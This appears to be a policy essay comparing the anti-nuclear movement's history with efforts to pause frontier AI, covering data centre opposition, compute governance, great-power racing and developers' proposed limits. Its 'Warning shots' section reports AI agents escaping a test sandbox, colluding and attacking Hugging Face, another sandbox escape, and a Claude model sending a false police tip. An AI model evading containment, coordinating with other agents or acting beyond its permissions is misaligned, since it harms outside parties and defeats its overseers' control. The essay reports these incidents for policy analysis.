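Developers abandoned at least 25 data centres in 2025 as local opposition grew, according to Heatmap, an energy news site. The research firm Sightline had only nine cancelled projects in its database in February 2026 and found that delays were more common, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026). More than a quarter of the 110 projects due to open in 2025 were late. Engelfried cites the group Data Center Watch, which found that opposition stalled or defeated over $150 billion worth of projects in 2025. That total includes stalled projects that may still go ahead.

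These counts don't record where developers go next, so they can't show how many cancelled projects moved elsewhere. Texas gives some idea of how much room there is to move. Customers there have asked to connect more than 474 gigawatts to the grid, about 90 percent of it for data centres. That is roughly 11 times what the whole country expects to add in 2027. Developers often apply in several places and build in one, and many of the proposals would fail even without protests. Counting every cancellation as a win would overstate the campaign's success, as Kolb's measure did for the anti-nuclear movement.

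The campaign could matter more from 2028. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the country will add 62.2 gigawatts that year, and builders haven't started on most of it. Thomas (2026), in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America’s Planned Data Centers*, expects pauses in some of the largest markets, but not the end of the boom. If the new governors delayed 41 percent of the 2028 total by a year, about 25 gigawatts would be postponed, more than ten times what local moratoriums have delayed. The remaining 37 gigawatts would be about as much as in 2027, so capacity would still grow quickly, but the pace would stop increasing.

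This is a rough upper estimate, because the 41 percent comes from a different list of projects and a governor who promised to "rein in" data centres may only want them to pay more. Morgan Stanley expected Abbott's audit to disrupt schedules rather than cause a collapse.

Moving data centres abroad would not always avoid opposition. On 6 November more than 100 groups began two days of protests in 15 European countries, and Khanna also reports opposition in Chile and India. Khanna expects the AI build-out to continue but become slower and more expensive.

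Even large delays in building data centres would not amount to an AI pause. A company short of computing power can still train a frontier model if it puts training ahead of serving customers, and better algorithms let it do more with the computers it has. A shortage of computing power might slow frontier AI somewhat, but it might also slow the ordinary uses that pause advocates don't want to stop.

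### Should pause groups join in?

The data centre campaign is tempting for pause groups because it is strong. PauseAI wants to show politicians that voters care about AI, but its own protests have been small. Opponents of data centres have won dozens of local votes and helped elect governors. Alex McCoy of Humans First thinks talk of extinction won't bring people out to protest, and can point to these results.

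Some politicians have already connected opposition to data centres with fears about AI itself. The bill from Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would stop new data centres above 20 megawatts, and Ocasio-Cortez defends it by citing the "existential harm" that AI poses to society. The closure of the Shoreham nuclear plant suggests that broad coalitions can work. People who feared radiation needed help from people angry about their electricity bills to close it, and neither group had to adopt the other's reasons.

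PauseAI nevertheless distances itself from general anti-AI sentiment to avoid looking Luddite. It wants support from politicians and AI researchers who like technology and might not join a group that opposed every new data centre. It also does not want to halt a data centre that runs hospital software or an existing chatbot.

PauseAI rules out violence for a related reason. It wants the movement to look worthy of support, and one attack in the movement's name could make its allies in parliament back away. The battle at Malville did similar damage to the French anti-nuclear movement. Such violence would be harder to prevent in a larger and looser coalition, since PauseAI can set rules for its own volunteers but not for everyone else who is angry about AI.

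The New York order points towards community funds, local hiring, cleaner power and fairer electricity bills. Those terms could satisfy many residents, and the data centres would then open with the public's consent. A pause group that had spent years helping to win them would be no closer to a treaty on frontier AI. Anton Leicht fears that a broad coalition will drop existential risk, and this could happen even if everyone acts in good faith, because the members would be satisfied by different things.

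Pause groups could still cooperate with the campaign on narrower demands without merging with it. For example, they might call for a rule requiring large data centres to report when someone uses them to train a frontier model. Residents would have little reason to object, and checking compliance with a future treaty would require that information. Such a rule would do more for a pause than moving a data centre to another county.

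## Where does the comparison between nuclear power and AI fail?

Most of the differences between nuclear power and AI make AI harder to stop, so the anti-nuclear movement's success is less encouraging for AI pause coalitions. AI companies can earn money sooner than reactor owners could, customers want more AI than the companies can supply, and governments fear falling behind their rivals. Some other differences weaken the precedent's warning about the harm a pause could do. An AI pause would not lead anyone to burn more coal, and a paused AI industry could probably restart faster than the nuclear industry has.

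Korzekwa described several of these differences in 2023, using case studies of nuclear power, geoengineering and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. He thought the nuclear case would be a better guide if powerful AI turned out to need large facilities and easily tracked equipment. The biggest AI projects still need both, but much else has changed since he wrote.

### Who profits, and how soon

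Nuclear power had low value capture, meaning that those who built reactors could keep little of the benefit as profit or power. Reactor owners couldn't charge for cleaner air. Korzekwa considers doubt about who stood to gain the biggest reason to question whether such cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Society may have given up a great deal without any powerful company giving up much.

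AI companies and their investors expect to keep far more. When Korzekwa wrote, Microsoft had recently invested $10 billion in OpenAI. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic alone spent nearly that much on computing in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors valued the company at roughly $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading, according to the Associated Press article *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026).

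These figures show what investors hope for, and competition could still pass most of the benefit on to customers. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology. But falling prices also give a company a reason to oppose a pause, since it has to keep releasing better models to charge more than its competitors.

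Delay would also hurt an AI company less than it hurt a utility that was paying interest on billions of dollars tied up in a half-built reactor. An AI company that postpones a training run may lose ground to a competitor, but it can use the same chips to serve paying customers.

The market for AI is also growing, whereas American reactor orders collapsed when growth in electricity demand slowed after 1973. Sevilla estimates in *Is a compute crunch coming?* that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, is growing much faster than the capacity to supply them. Opponents of reactors often fought companies that no longer needed the plants. Pause campaigners can't count on weak demand to help them unless the AI boom ends. If it did, their position would be much more like that of the anti-nuclear movement in 1975.

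### What people would use instead

The best-documented harm from the stall in reactor construction, deaths from coal pollution, has no counterpart in an AI pause. Coal and gas made reactors fairly easy to give up, but burning coal also caused most of the deaths that critics blame on the stall. The nearest substitutes for a new frontier model are existing models and human labour, and neither causes pollution comparable to coal's.

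An AI pause would deprive people of whatever only better models could provide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Dario Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. His own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Amodei's company sells AI, and nobody can check his forecast yet. But if it is even partly right, a long pause would be a much greater sacrifice than giving up one way of making electricity.

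The benefits lost to a worldwide pause would also be hard to see. Germans and Italians could look across the border at France to learn what life with reactors was like. If every country stopped developing AI, none would be left to show the others what they were missing. This gives people who fear that a mistaken pause would last for decades a stronger case than they would have from the nuclear precedent alone.

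### Visible buildings, hidden work

The purpose of any nuclear plant built in the United States becomes obvious early on. Korzekwa points out that a data centre training an AI may be hard to tell from one updating a search engine. Large data centres are easy enough to find, but the same chips can be used to train a frontier model one month and run it for customers the next.

Opponents of a reactor could question its design at a public licensing hearing. AI companies face no equivalent hearing, and Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that outsiders can't see what happens inside these companies. Anthropic proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI does, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power among uses. The figures on computing power would matter most for a pause, because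 they could show whether a company was still training large models.

Someone would have to check the figures, and so far the companies control much of what a checker can reveal. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that publishing it could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where redactions affected them, which is more than outsiders could do a few years ago.

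Chips are easier to track than what people do with them. Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues that governments have significant leverage because frontier AI depends on large amounts of computing power from one specialised supply chain. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China. The US and Chinese governments therefore have authority over roughly four fifths of it.

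That leverage has limits. Stewart reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia. The amount of equipment to track is also growing quickly. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, a complete count of the world's AI chips would cover less than a third of total capacity a year later. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, Josh You finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown somewhat more slowly, about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

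A treaty on frontier AI would need inspections inside data centres and a continuous record of chip sales. Reactor regulators had a much simpler job. But this difference weakens the encouraging reading of the anti-nuclear precedent less than most others do, because developers of the largest models still need huge buildings and rare equipment.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Austria stopped its nuclear programme by leaving one finished plant switched off. Governments can't shut down an open-weight model this way, because its developer lets anyone download the numbers that determine how it behaves. Once thousands of people have copies, a ban can make using them illegal but can't remove them all.

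Open-weight models can already do dangerous work. In an Epoch AI test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, the Chinese open-weight model GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It identified the weaknesses from security fixes that had not yet reached users. American companies also rely on such models. The Republican chairs of two House committees warned that removing the Chinese ones would take years, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026).

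Opponents closed the Shoreham nuclear plant after its owner had built it, but campaigners against an open-weight model would have to act before its release. A company could also lose control of a private model if someone stole a copy. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic delayed its next model partly to protect its files from theft.

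However, because AI models are easy to copy, a pause in development would also leave the public with a larger share of the technology's benefits than the halt in reactor construction did. A utility that couldn't build a second reactor could get only a limited amount of extra electricity from its first, but an AI company that couldn't train a new model could add chips and offer its current one to many more people, who could keep finding uses for it. People who cite nuclear power's stall as a warning rarely account for this difference.

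### Training gets cheaper while reactors got dearer

American reactors became more expensive as companies built more of them, so a halt in construction tended to last even without a ban. By contrast, a given AI result gets cheaper to match over time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that better algorithms cut the computation required to about a sixth of the previous year's level.

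If that continued, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need fewer than 100 in four years. Reaching that point would take ten years if the number needed halved every year. Better chips would shorten the time further.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. A law that applied only above that amount would not have covered them. But Kaplan calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because researchers need it to test their ideas.

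A pause that restricted large experiments would therefore slow the improvement in algorithms, as Heninger argues, so a forecast of sixfold annual gains is probably too high during one. Officials would still have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, and each reduction would affect more companies and universities, a problem nuclear regulators never faced.

Korzekwa raises a related doubt about whether limits on using a technology also hold back its development. They did for nuclear power, because engineers learned to build reactors by building them, but AI companies can learn a great deal without selling anything. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that the recent speed-up at Anthropic was about 1.3 to 3 times. Most of it probably came from AI that the company's own researchers were using. Rules that only kept new models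 off the market could leave this work untouched, so licensing finished products, which held back reactors, would not be enough to stop frontier AI.

### Rivals who fear each other's machines

Fear of being dominated by a rival had little to do with power reactors, but it shapes much of the argument about AI. The first reason *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives against a pause is that authoritarian states must not build AI first. Amodei estimates that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart from each other and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

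Like Grace, Carlsmith thinks people exaggerate how much rivalry forces countries to race. In Carlsmith's example, the chance of human extinction is 50 percent if a country races to build superintelligence, 60 percent if its rival builds it first, and 10 percent if both hold back.

A country that expects its rival to race should then race too, since racing would lower its risk and might let it win. But if the rival holds back, racing would cut humanity's chance of survival from 90 percent to 50 percent. If extinction has a value of zero, racing would be worthwhile only if a future the country controlled was more than 0.9 ÷ 0.5 = 1.8 times as good as a shared one. Game theorists call this kind of situation a stag hunt, in which each side prefers to cooperate as long as it expects the other to.

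The percentages are only an illustration. Carlsmith adds that a government that doesn't believe in the danger might race no matter what its rival did, and nothing in the history of nuclear power shows how to persuade such a government. This may be the most serious weakness of the nuclear precedent as a guide to a worldwide halt.

Amodei and his critics disagree about how much caution the rivalry with China allows. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei argues that the United States has other ways of holding China back and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions. Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, replies in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably necessary. He would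 pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

### One system or many reactors

The danger from reactors grows roughly in proportion to their number. Korzekwa gives the example of someone worried about nuclear waste, who will think two plants are about twice as bad as one. A country that closes half its reactors removes about half the danger from its own plants, and most of the remaining danger falls on people nearby.

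A single powerful AI system might endanger everyone. Suppose ten developers around the world each have a 5 percent chance of causing a global catastrophe, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40 percent. If a country shuts down the one developer it hosts, the risk to its citizens falls only to 37 percent.

Korzekwa concludes that even if norms and regulation worked as well against AI as they did against nuclear power, they might not be enough. Countries completed hundreds of reactors while the anti-nuclear movement was winning. The movement could still count each cancelled plant as a gain, but a pause coalition that stopped nine out of ten AI developers might only delay the outcome it feared.

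But larger stakes also justify stricter rules. Carlsmith argues that a company whose mistake could kill everyone should have to present a safety case at least as detailed as those regulators now require for nuclear power or commercial flight, and that a neutral third party should have to approve it. Someone who believes reactors were overregulated could consistently accept the same rules for AI.

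Some of AI's dangers may grow with use, as a reactor's do. More agents in the hands of criminals probably means more fraud and hacking. Stewart reports Epoch AI's upper estimate that nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist. Ordinary regulation suits these dangers better than it suits the chance that one system gets out of control, because even a partial reduction in misuse helps.

### Would a paused industry forget how to build AI?

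In an online discussion among effective altruists, Ulrik Horn objected to a slogan he had heard on podcasts about AI policy, that governments overregulated nuclear power until it died and should not do the same to AI. He thought it was a misleading summary of a complicated history, and he doubted that the same thing could happen to AI.

Horn tested the slogan by describing what a literal repeat would involve. Governments would keep changing the rules, and companies would have to stop large training runs halfway. AI would become too expensive to compete with human workers and would never spread widely. When governments later loosened the rules, the industry would be unable to restart because its best people would have left and nobody would remember how to build language models cheaply.

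Nuclear power lost skilled workers and suppliers for lack of orders. Engineers have better reactor designs that have barely been used, but companies can't build many of them until they replace those workers and suppliers. Horn thought AI depended much less on continuity in its workforce and supply chain.

There are good reasons to agree with him. During a pause on frontier training, companies would still run existing models, chipmakers would still sell chips, engineers would still improve smaller systems, and published papers and code would remain available. Some knowledge could fade, because few people have run the largest training projects and companies keep many of their methods secret. But better chips would partly make up for this, and Barnett worries that companies could instead train far more capable models almost as soon as a pause ended.

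A participant who knew the energy industry well replied that Horn had confused why nuclear power became uncompetitive with how to revive it now. The participant thought overregulation had played a huge part in making it uncompetitive, even if the slogan oversimplified it. Reviving nuclear power would take regulatory reform along with lasting political support, new suppliers, better technology and payment for electricity that is both clean and reliable. The participant also agreed that some people repeat the slogan by reflex, because it fits what they already believe about regulation.

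Horn accepted the distinction and deferred to experts on the history, but still thought that other examples, such as slow approval of vaccines, would better support the case against overregulation. His objection still holds, because even if regulation had been the main cause of the nuclear stall, AI would not necessarily take decades to recover from similar rules. An AI pause would probably be easier to reverse, which weakens the warning. It also means that a pause would need constant political support to last, since lost skills and suppliers would do little to prolong it.

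### Developers who ask for limits

The leading AI developers have publicly asked for limits on their own work, whereas the companies that built reactors did not ask governments to limit how quickly reactors improved. After Three Mile Island, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, but they still wanted to run their existing plants and finish the ones they were building.

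On 30 November 2026 Amodei proposed a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside each company, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and measures to control the pace of frontier AI development. In September he had said that he wanted to slow down now but not in 2023 because earlier models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. He argued that researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He still calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable".

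OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published the same day, calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, also say it is imperative to keep building smarter AI. As Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

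Reactor regulators had a clear measure of what they were regulating, but AI progress is harder to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Kaplan published Anthropic's figures in response but warned of several drawbacks, including that the score reflects only the first stage of training. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, models learn skills such as writing code and solving science problems. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its models much more capable.

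Both companies have also delayed some of their own work. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Anthropic delayed its next model by at least six weeks, and will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve future ones. Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in such a close race, but forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimate that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days.

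AI companies have mixed motives for supporting shared rules. Such rules would protect a cautious company from less cautious competitors, but could also burden newcomers more than established firms. In October, Politico published a bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, and safety advocates thought it weaker than the main bill already there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Amodei does, however, ask for less liability protection than the nuclear industry received. He argues that obeying AI safety laws should not shield a company from lawsuits.

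These statements make it harder to dismiss fear of AI as ignorance, the way supporters of nuclear power often dismissed protesters' fears. They also weaken the part of the warning about frightened outsiders imposing rules on experts who know better. But they don't bring a pause much closer, because politicians who want to respond to public alarm can now adopt the developers' own proposals, which would let development continue.

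### Warning shots

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether its models could exploit vulnerable software. The models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) reports that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew whose models were responsible. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI disclosed its part five days later. METR later found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated had communicated with one another, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

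Three Mile Island is the closest nuclear comparison to the break-in, because both frightened people more than they harmed them. Booth reports that the break-in's immediate consequences were limited but could have been much worse in a hospital or a power grid. Amodei named the break-in as one of his two reasons for wanting to slow down. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

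The American government responded differently to the two events. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission could impose new requirements on every plant after 1979, and did. No American agency had comparable power over AI companies in 2026, so most of the response has been voluntary. On 29 September AI companies signed voluntary commitments with President Trump. Six of the companies have since agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Congress is considering several bills but has passed none.

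Courts and foreign regulators may do more. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of poor safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026). The European Commission, which can already fine AI companies, reportedly plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December.

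The strongest American action of the year, the forced withdrawal of Anthropic's two most advanced models, came a month before the break-in, so the break-in can't explain it. But reactor accidents sometimes took more than a year to change policy, as Chernobyl did in Italy, so five months is too short to judge the break-in's eventual effect.

Most people who feared a reactor lived fairly near one, but an AI agent can attack a computer anywhere. An expert quoted in CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* said that what happens inside frontier AI companies now clearly affects everyone outside them. Such attacks have probably affected public opinion already, since sign-ups to PauseAI's campaign surged in September after reports of AI agents hacking companies.

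AI incidents also happen more often than major reactor accidents, which happened three times from 1979 to 2011. OpenAI's September sandbox escape came two months after the break-in. In October Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites during evaluations and internal use. In one case a Claude model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable, according to Fortune. Frequent small incidents might build support for strict rules, or people might get used to the incidents.

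Korzekwa notes that opponents of nuclear power still cite accidents from decades ago, but he isn't sure how much the accidents changed policy and how much they just gave opponents a vivid example. He also warns that the public may draw an unexpected lesson from a disaster. He thinks Chernobyl was a strong argument for designing reactors responsibly, but many people concluded that nuclear power should end. After an AI disaster, people might demand a pause, or better sandboxes and more spending on computer security.

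### The differences compared

| Difference | Nuclear power | Frontier AI | Reading it weakens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Profit and demand | Slow returns, and slowing demand after 1973 | Faster returns and demand above supply | Encouragement |
| Substitutes | Coal and gas, with deadly smoke | Existing models and human labour | Both |
| Visibility | The site reveals the activity | Sites are visible, but their use is not | Encouragement, partly |
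| Copying | Each plant needs its own construction | Anyone can copy a released model | Both |
| Cost over time | Rose in the United States | Falls as algorithms improve | Encouragement |
| Rivalry | Little fear of other countries' reactors | Strong fear of falling behind | Encouragement |
| How risk scales | Roughly with the number of reactors | One system might endanger everyone | Both |
| Recovery after a halt | Slow, because skills and suppliers disappear | Probably fast | Warning, and hopes of a lasting halt |
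| Developers' position | Wanted to keep building | Ask for limits but reject a pause | Both |
| Warning shots | Rare, with a regulator ready to act | Frequent, with a mostly voluntary American response | Encouragement, so far |
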